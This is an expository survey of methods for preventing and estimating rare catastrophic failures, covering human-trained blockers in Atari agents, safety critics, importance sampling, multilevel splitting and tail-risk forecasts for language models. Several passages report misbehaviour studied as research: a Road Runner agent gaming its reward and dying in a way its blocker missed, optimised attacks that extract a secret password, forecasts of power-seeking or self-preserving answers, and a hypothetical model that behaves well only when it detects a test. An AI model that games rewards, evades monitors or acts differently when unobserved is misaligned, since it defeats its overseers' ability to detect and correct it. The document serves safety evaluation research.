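Fear models learn only after the agent has caused some catastrophes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people prevent catastrophes instead. Two of the researchers watched agents learn to play Atari games and stepped in whenever an agent was about to do something they had defined as catastrophic. After 4.5 hours, they trained a neural network, called a *blocker*, to imitate their decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. They set its threshold low, so that it would block some safe actions rather than miss a dangerous one.

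In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was the agent shooting its own barriers. The agents learned both games without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for causing catastrophes.

A large penalty without a blocker worked less well. Agents trained that way kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, in Pong again because they forgot what they had learned about the danger. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

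Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in many ways. An early blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. The agent then learned that dying at the right moment let it replay the first level for more points, and it found a way of dying, in the top right corner of the screen, that the blocker did not recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

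Human attention limits how far this method can go. Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about four and a half hours. It took so little time because an untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. If it had attempted one only every 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

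All these catastrophes could also be avoided at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. They would have needed much more foresight if the critical mistake had come hundreds of frames before the catastrophe.

### Practising where failure is cheap

Safety critics can predict failures more than a moment ahead. Srinivasan and colleagues train theirs in a practice environment where failure is acceptable, then use it to restrict the agent while it learns a harder task. In one simulated test, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and a robot without a critic fell about three times as often. In another simulated test, a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. The limit on the predicted chance of failure worked as intended there.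 An agent with a limit of 0.2 crossed the bridge, while one with a limit of 0.05 took the long way round.

The critic's score for an action depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. If the training data come from a clumsy early policy, even a careful action looks dangerous, because clumsy actions tend to follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data from a policy that already stays within the critic's limit.

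They also prove that the chance of failure stays below the limit, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right about every state and action it was trained on, the practice data must cover everything the agent meets later, and a safe action must always exist. A hazard that appears only in the new task violates the second assumption.

A critic can instead start out cautious about anything unfamiliar. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the training objective, which the program minimises:

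α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of actions the current policy would take).

This raises the danger scores of actions that the policy is now likely to choose and lowers the scores of actions in the recorded data. An action that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher danger score than it would from the data alone. In tests on simulated robots, the method caused up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards.

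When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to zero, there were still "quite a few failures". They attribute these mainly to the critic's errors early in training. If the critic learns about danger only from a signal that arrives after a failure, the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn anything. Their guarantee also applies to the probability of failure, and even a small probability produces some failures over enough episodes.

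### Why a critic's score is not a probability

Discounting alone can make an action's score lower than its probability of failure, so a limit of 0.05 may allow more than a 5% chance of failure. With γ = 0.95, an action that leads to certain failure 50 steps later scores 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and would pass a limit of 0.1. Setting γ to 1 removes the discounting, but training may then no longer settle on a unique answer. Also, if some risk remains at every step, the agent will almost certainly fail eventually whatever it does, so every action scores close to 1.

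Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *EigenSafe*. They describe the outputs of most learned safety critics as surrogates that nobody has calibrated to the real chance of staying safe. Their alternative starts from the probability of surviving t steps from a state x, which for large t is approximately

c × φ(x) × κᵗ.

The number κ is the long-run chance of surviving each further step, and it is the same for every starting state. If κ is 0.999, the chance of survival falls by about 63% every 1,000 steps. The function φ gives each state's relative chance of long-run survival, so a state with twice the φ of another has twice the chance. κ and φ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that moves survival probabilities forward one step. EigenSafe learns both from recorded steps, without a discount.

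This ties the score more closely to a real probability than discounting does, but φ alone is only a relative measure because the constant c is unknown. Jang and colleagues compared EigenSafe with other algorithms by how much reward their agents earned and how long they survived. EigenSafe balanced the two better in four simulated tasks, which is indirect evidence that its estimates were more accurate.

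Jang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pour almonds into a pan without spilling any. The training data included 150 successful attempts and 203 failures. At each step, the robot considered 50 possible actions and ranked them by safety score. Over 20 trials per setting, choosing higher-ranked actions generally led to fewer accidents, but the top-ranked action did worse than this trend, and the tenth-ranked did best. The researchers think the highest scores often went to actions unlike any in the training data, where the estimates are unreliable.

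Fixing the time horizon gives the score a clearer meaning. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts the chance of staying safe for a set number of steps, which can be compared directly with how often agents stay safe for that long. However, its estimate is deliberately pessimistic and ignores any danger beyond the horizon. Like intrinsic fear, the method stores unsafe examples separately so that they stay in the training data when failures become rare. The paper says this helps keep the predictions calibrated, but replaying unsafe examples more often than they occur would inflate the predicted risk unless the training corrects for it.

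Missing data can cause the opposite error. Some algorithms learn which states tend to follow each action, but if failure ends an episode, the states that would have come later are never recorded. Suppose two routes lead to the same goal, but the agent dies on half its trips along one of them. An algorithm that compares only the recorded futures can rate the deadly route too highly. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies this bias and corrects it by accounting for the futures that failure removed. In its navigation and walking tasks, the correction improved both survival and the rate of reaching the goal.

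### When a good prediction leads to a bad intervention

A critic that predicts failures accurately can still do harm when the agent acts on its warnings. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Intervention Paradox* with a small language model trained to predict whether a larger one was about to fail at a task. Given one failing case and one successful case, it rated the failing one as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the larger model's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best.

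The effect of intervening on the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. Intervention helped in a household simulation where the models nearly always failed anyway. There it raised one model's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Catastrophes are at the other extreme, with p close to zero. If p is 1 in 1,000, r is 50% and d is 1%, the intervention ruins about 20 successes for every failure it prevents. It may still be worthwhile, because a fatal crash is far more than 20 times as bad as an abandoned trip, and the formula gives all failures and successes equal weight. For rare events, however, giving a safety critic a response that does little harm to a successful run, such as slowing down, matters more than slightly improving its ranking.

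### Finding failures that almost never happen

When an agent rarely fails, even a simulator produces few failures to learn from. If an agent fails in 1 of every 100,000 episodes, about 95% of tests with 5,000 ordinary episodes would find no failures. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (Šehić and Karamehmedović, 2020) gives the number of episodes needed to estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of δ as about 1/(δ²p). For this agent, a 10% relative error would require about 10 million episodes.

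*Importance sampling* reduces the number by making dangerous conditions common in the test and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate from n episodes is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 is on ice and a car crashes on 1% of icy trips, or 1 in 100,000 trips overall. The testers simulate ice on half of 5,000 trips and see about 25 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.002/5,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 20%.

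The method can go badly wrong if the testers have overlooked another danger. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 100,000 dry trips, which doubles the true crash rate. About 97.5% of the time, the 2,500 dry trips in the test would contain no crash, leaving the estimate at half the true rate. In the remaining cases, a single dry crash would raise the estimate about fortyfold.

*Multilevel splitting* does not require testers to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. It needs a measure of how close each episode came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. Testers define a series of increasingly dangerous events F₁, F₂, …, F_L, each contained in the one before, with failure itself as the last. Then

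p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_{L−1}).

In the usual version, a program does the following:

1. It runs 1,000 random episodes and finds the gap that the closest 10% fall within.
2. It makes small random changes to those episodes to produce 1,000 that all fall within that gap, rejecting any change that makes the gap too wide.
3. It finds the closest 10% of the new episodes, and repeats until the gap reaches zero.

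Each level is ten times rarer than the one before, so five levels reach 1 in 100,000. The relative error at each level is √[(1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1)], or 9.5%. If the samples are independent, the total relative error is √5 × 9.5%, or about 21%. Ordinary testing would need 2.2 million episodes to match the accuracy of these 5,000.

Real samples are not independent, because episodes made from the same original resemble each other. If this quadrupled the variance at each of the last four levels, the total error would be 39%. A more serious problem is that splitting assumes near misses lead towards real failures. Šehić and Karamehmedović warn that the search can otherwise move in the wrong direction. If the closest passes happen at busy crossings but the collisions happen when low sun blinds the camera, the program will keep producing ever closer passes at crossings.

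Sometimes there is no obvious way to measure how close a case is to failure. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn a measure from examples, by comparing the internal representation of a new case with those of known failures. They estimate that splitting needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a 1-in-100,000 probability, while ordinary sampling needs 10 million. However, their method requires someone to supply labelled failures first.

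### Learning where to look from weaker agents

A nearly finished agent may fail too rarely to supply those examples, but earlier versions failed often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used those failures to train a predictor, f(x), that estimates the agent's chance of failing from starting condition x. The predictor is also given how far the agent's training had progressed, so it can learn that later versions fail less often.

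They tested this on a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls over. To find a failure, the program draws many random starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the agent from there. It repeats this until the agent fails.

The program can also estimate the overall failure rate by importance sampling. It tests each condition with a probability proportional to P(x) × √f(x), which gives the estimate with the lowest variance if f is accurate. The table compares both uses with random testing. It shows medians over five agents for finding a failure and, for estimating the rate, the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

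| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | Episodes to estimate the rate, random | Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The guided search needed a median of 198 times fewer episodes than random search to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate took 14 times fewer episodes for driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. This reduction is smaller because the search needs only one failure of any kind, while an accurate estimate requires sampling every kind. A random search for a humanoid failure took about 77 hours of computing time, while the guided search took six minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

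Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in the random tests, so the tests could not rank those 36. With the predictor, Uesato and colleagues could pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select.

A poorly calibrated predictor can still help to produce an accurate failure rate, as long as it does not give a very low score to conditions in which the agent fails. If every value of f were ten times too high, the same conditions would still rank highest, and the weights would cancel the error in the final estimate. The climate researchers who steered simulations towards heat waves used an inaccurate emulator in the same way.

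In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) apply a related idea to language models. They make a model fail more often, then extrapolate back to its normal failure rate.

### Testing self-driving cars in simulation

The driving test above was simple because only the shape of the track varied between starting conditions. Real traffic adds other drivers, pedestrians, weather and faulty sensors. Lecture slides titled *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) suggest that demonstrating airliner-level safety could take five years with 16 simulations running in parallel.

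The slides list three goals for such testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall failure rate. Engineers can fix a fault after finding a single failure, but a failure that requires a very unlikely coincidence may matter less than a common one. They also need the failure rate to decide whether the car is safe enough to release.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) pursue all three goals with one method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. The method fits a fast statistical model to the simulations run so far, uses that model to choose the next ones, and then refits it to include the new results. It treats the system under test as a black box, so testers need to see only whether the system fails.

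Even the best search cannot determine P(x), the frequency of each scenario on real roads. Importance sampling corrects for simulating too much ice, but the correction relies on the testers' assumption about how common ice is. If icy roads are three times as common as they assumed, the estimated rate of crashes on ice will be a third of the true rate, however many trips they simulate. Insurers have the same problem with the annual rates in their event sets.

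### Failures that never enter the training data

A search guided by past failures can miss new ones. Besides using their predictor, Uesato and colleagues tested agents on the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but still fell when started in others, so the search found no failures. A predictor trained on weaker agents would also miss the final agent's failures if they were entirely different. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but random tests are unlikely to catch a failure that happens once in 100,000 episodes.

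Importance sampling and splitting work for dangers that are merely rare, such as the child behind the van, but they cannot find a failure whose cause, such as a brake fault, is missing from the simulator. People are particularly hard to simulate because, as Saunders and colleagues note, it is difficult to predict how they will change their behaviour in response to an AI system.

Learning from real failures avoids this problem when the failures do little harm. The robot arm could learn from 203 real failures because they usually just spilled some almonds, but nobody could collect that many fatal crashes to train an agent.

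A critic cannot learn about danger without examples of failure. If I(s) is 0 for every recorded state, a score of zero for every action satisfies the recursion perfectly. The critic would then approve every action, and its training error would not reveal the problem. EigenSafe has an equivalent flaw, since κ = 1 and the same φ for every state fit such data exactly. The conservative critic would still give higher risk scores to actions that the agent has rarely tried, but it could not distinguish harmless new actions from fatal ones. If the policy's actions match those on record, the two averages in the extra term cancel out and the scores are no longer raised.

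An agent has to learn about such dangers in some other way. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent with a good model of the world could work out that an action is catastrophic without trying it, as chemists know to avoid substances that no human has been exposed to. Jang and colleagues propose using large pretrained models as a source of common sense about hazards. Neither group tested its suggestion.

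## Estimating how often a language model will fail in rare cases

A safety critic needs examples of failure, and a well-trained language model produces few before its release. Developers test a model on thousands of queries, but the public may send it billions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. Several new methods can estimate probabilities this small from far fewer samples, provided someone has defined the failure in advance.

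### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random. The probability of a complete answer is the product of these probabilities:

P(answer | query) = P(token 1 | query) × P(token 2 | query, token 1) × …

A failure can be rare for two reasons. The input may be rare, such as an oddly worded request that nearly always gets past the model's safety training. Or the input may be ordinary and the harmful output rare, so that the model might refuse the same request 9,999 times and then comply.

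Let p(x) be the chance that a single answer to query x is a failure. The overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over the queries people send. If one query in 10,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. The rate is the same if every query causes a failure one time in 10,000, but the two cases need different tests. Repeating a single query many times can reveal failures that are spread across all queries, but it will almost always miss a failure that only one query in 10,000 causes.

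### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests sample only one or a few answers to each query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the harmful answers that such tests miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at random. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

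| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on the first test but ended ten percentage points apart.

With so many answers, even a very good judge can distort the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave any. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge raised false alarms less often than this, at least on that model's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more when failures are rarer.

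### Estimating the risk of one query with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes too much computation for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed with importance sampling, the same method that corrects the results of a driving test that simulates ice more often than it occurs. They made an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from it, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

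Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a query once in 10,000 times. A sample of 500 of its answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, 500 samples from it contain about 100 harmful answers, with an average weight of 1/2,000. The estimated rate for the original model is then 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

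On the harmful requests, and on tests of flattery and made-up facts, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The brute-force estimates used only 10,000 answers per query, and the comparison on the harmful requests left out any query for which none of those answers was harmful. These results are therefore good evidence that the method is accurate for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but little evidence that it is accurate for smaller ones, although it produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion.

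The altered model must stay close to the original, because small differences multiply over a long answer. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, all in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. A few answers with enormous weights can then account for most of the estimate. The altered model can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, in which case most estimates will be too low.

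*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended importance sampling to much rarer events. Earlier methods built the altered model using examples of the failure, which can be hard to find because the failure is rare. The new method instead needs only a definition of the event and a smooth measure that can guide the search towards it. It also keeps the altered model from drifting too far from the original.

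They tested it on more than 300 harmless events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small early language model, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. Even counting the training of the altered model, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

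### Splitting an answer before it is finished

Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting, like the method that copies climate simulations heading for a heat wave, so they don't need an altered model. Their program starts many answers to the same query and pauses them at set points. It groups the unfinished answers by the model's internal activity, which can indicate early on whether an answer is likely to be harmful. It then copies answers from small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

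Suppose that 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and that two of them seem likely to fail. The program might generate 50 continuations from the 98 that look harmless, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and 50 from the other two, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the second group fail and none of the first do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

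Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it noisier. If nothing in the first half of an answer distinguishes the failures, the program has no way to choose which answers to copy, and most runs may still find no failures.

### Small rewordings can change the risk enormously

An accurate estimate for one query may not apply to another that means the same thing. Angell and colleagues used a language model to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

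That comparison is the worst case, and the lower figure is too small for the brute-force test to have checked. But under ordinary sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did soon produce harmful answers. A developer who tests one wording thousands of times can therefore be badly wrong about the risk when millions of people ask the same question in their own words. To estimate that risk, the developer also needs to know how p(x) varies between queries.

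### Forecasting the riskiest query in deployment

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p(x) that a model will meet in n queries from a much smaller test of m queries. Their *Gumbel-tail method* has four steps:

1. Estimate p(x), the chance of the harmful behaviour, for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This stretches probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and 50% has a score of 0.37.
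3. Rank the scores and fit a straight line to the ten highest, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, estimated as i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the highest score in a large batch approximately follows a *Gumbel distribution*, under which the chance of exceeding ψ is

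1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β).

The constants μ and β set the curve's position and spread. When ψ is high, ε is small and 1 − exp(−ε) ≈ ε, so the logarithm of the chance is about (μ − ψ)/β, a straight line in ψ. The chance that the highest score in a batch of k queries exceeds a high level is about k times the chance for a single query, so the line for single queries is parallel and lower by ln k.

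Setting S = 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and p(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

In peaks-over-threshold terms, the method assumes that the scores have a generalized Pareto tail with shape parameter ξ = 0. Insurers usually estimate ξ from their losses, but ten scores would be too few to estimate it well.

Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. The forecasts are:

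| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest p(x) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The developer has probably never seen the model fail, but should expect one of 100,000 users to send a query on which it fails about once in every 60 attempts. This forecast depends heavily on the few scores used to make it. If the line had the same value at 100 queries but were ten times lower at 1,000 queries, at 1 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about fifty times lower, at roughly 1 in 3,000.

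Even if no single query has a high p(x), a failure can be likely across many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a p(x) of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues therefore also used the fitted tail to forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then calculated the probability that each of several Claude models would reply to a request with one particular harmful sentence, which they could do directly, without sampling any replies. They used the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the actual values.

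The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For both figures to hold, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the queries, underestimated it 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger. It has the same weakness as the hurricane curve fitted to every storm, because the many ordinary queries largely determine its tail.

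The single harmful sentence was a convenient substitute for the real danger, since a model can convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. They included only substances for which no query in a sample of 100 had a 50% or higher probability of producing the term, since those are the cases in which a developer would want a forecast. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often instructions from a company using the model would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Answers to such questions may poorly predict what a model does when it acts on a computer.

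### When the test contains the wrong queries

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers adapt their requests to a model's weaknesses or ordinary users find new uses for the model. The ten highest test scores may then be a poor basis for predicting the highest scores among later queries.

Forecasts can fail even without such a change. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify three sources of error:

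- *Noise.* The highest of 1,000 scores may really be a one-in-5,000 score. Treating it as one in 1,000 makes the risk seem to rise too fast, so forecasts based on ten scores tend to be too high. This may help to explain why only 34% of the earlier forecasts were underestimates.
- *Curvature.* The logarithm of S may not be a straight line. If the tail is heavier than the method assumes, the forecast will tend to be too low.
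- *A missing kind of query.* If the riskiest kind of query is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the others.

The third source can cause severe underestimates. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised to extract it. A test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

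Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts that others had marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. It underpredicted the highest risk for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, about eight times as many, was about 60 times too low. These results give reason to doubt that the forecast would underestimate risk as rarely for real users as it did for machine-written requests.

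Their remedy is to train the model itself so that its risks follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the training included many examples of the optimised attacks, so the result does not show that a forecast can account for a kind of attack that was also missing from training.

Angell and colleagues combined their query-level estimates with a similar forecast. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests would have had some wordings in each group. This made the test easier, because few of the requests in the 70% would have been entirely new.

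### Estimating a probability without finding an example

The methods so far need to produce a failure, or at least measure how likely one is for each query. Neither may be possible when the dangerous input is extremely hard to find. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give an example from cryptography. A *hash function* scrambles its input into a string of digits. For SHA-256, a standard hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so estimating that output's probability by search would give zero. But the outputs behave as if they were random, so anyone who knows how the function works can estimate the probability of each as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

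Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, named this problem *low-probability estimation* and studied it with small language models. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular token after a random string, such as a jumble of English words or pieces of computer code. The models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness was in the input. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, which the researchers measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only about 65,500 runs. That many random inputs would have a 99% chance of producing no examples of a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

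Their importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely. When the search found none that produced it, the estimate was zero.

The alternative uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Wu and Hilton recorded the 512 numbers that each model computed just before choosing a token. They split each set of numbers into two parts, one pointing towards the token whose probability they wanted to estimate and one containing everything else. They then combined every first part with every second part, so 65,500 runs gave 65,500², or about 4.3 billion, artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets that would make the model choose that token.

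The method treats the two parts as independent, although the calculation only ensures that they are uncorrelated. If the model chooses the token only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large for one input in 1,000, independence would make the probability one in a million. But if something in the network prevents both from being large at once, the true probability is zero. Dependence could also cause an underestimate, but in these tests the method's estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

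Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than this recombination method, and both more accurate than random sampling. But they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which someone estimating an unknown risk would not have. They made this adjustment partly because their scoring rule could not handle estimates of zero.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the recombination step with multilevel splitting. Splitting usually makes small changes to an input, which is awkward for text because words cannot change gradually. Activations can, so their program searches among activations instead:

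1. It records activations from ordinary inputs and rescales them to remove correlations.
2. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t, to the rescaled numbers.
3. It draws many points from that distribution and calculates how far the chosen token is from winning at each. This margin is the token's score minus the highest score of any other token.
4. It applies splitting, with this margin as the measure of closeness, until the margin reaches zero. The small random steps that create new points favour those that are plausible under the fitted distribution.

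The program never has to find a text that produces the token.

On the same small models, this method largely avoided the input searches' estimates of zero and the upward bias of recombination. When the scoring rule penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, the method was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer one. Its errors varied more from token to token. When the rule penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because its estimates tended to be high.

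The result depends on the fitted distribution, as it does when an insurer extrapolates from past losses. In tuning, replacing Student's t with a normal distribution typically multiplied the error score by five. Even with Student's t, some estimates for random strings of hexadecimal digits were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tail. Their distribution also treats the rescaled numbers as independent, so the problem with recombination partly remains. Some activations that the program finds may not correspond to any possible text.

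Both papers on activations studied models with at most four layers, inputs of independent random tokens, and failures consisting of a single token. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as a guarantee of safety.

### Failures that nobody has specified

Each of these methods needs a rule for deciding whether an output counts as a failure. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make choosing this rule the first stage of any such analysis. They studied how often a small model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read, which a standard readability formula can measure. Not every way a model could cause a disaster can be measured with such a formula.

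The Gumbel-tail forecast can predict a riskier query than any in the test, but only for the behaviour that the developer measured. If the test measured how often a model reveals dangerous information, the developer can't use the forecast to estimate how often the model would delete a customer's files.

A broader rule could help. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second language model as the judge, for example by asking it whether a program contains any bugs. A judge asked to look for any serious harm might recognise kinds of harm that nobody had listed, but only if they appeared in the samples. An altered model that complies with more forbidden requests may be no more likely to delete files, so importance sampling with that model could miss this danger even with a perfect judge.

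The splitting method of Liu and colleagues is more flexible because all its samples come from the original model. If researchers think of a new failure later, they can check the saved answers for it and still get an estimate that is correct on average. But the program used the old failure to choose which answers to continue, so the sample may contain few or no examples of the new one.

Researchers may also be able to estimate the risk of a known outcome without knowing what would trigger it. Wu and Hilton consider a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test and causes a catastrophe only in real use. They propose using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability, and defining catastrophe so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident. Any estimate clearly above zero would then be a warning, but it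 would not measure how often the catastrophe would happen in real use.

Nobody has shown that current methods could produce that warning. The trigger might have a probability far below one in a billion, the smallest that any of these studies checked. It might also produce activations unlike those of ordinary inputs, and recombination and activation-space splitting learn only from ordinary inputs. Both methods could then estimate a failure probability close to zero for a model that would fail whenever the trigger appeared.

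## Testing whether tail probabilities are calibrated

An estimated failure probability close to zero may mean that failure is almost impossible or that the estimator is wrong. The usual calibration checks can barely distinguish the two. Suppose an estimator assigns every case a zero chance of catastrophe when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Its probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by only 0.01 percentage points, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated by most summary measures.

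### Passing the usual test and failing on extremes

When outcomes differ in size, a forecaster can state a distribution F, where F(y) is the forecast chance that the outcome will be at most y. The usual test is to calculate F(y) for each observed outcome y. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of these values should lie between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

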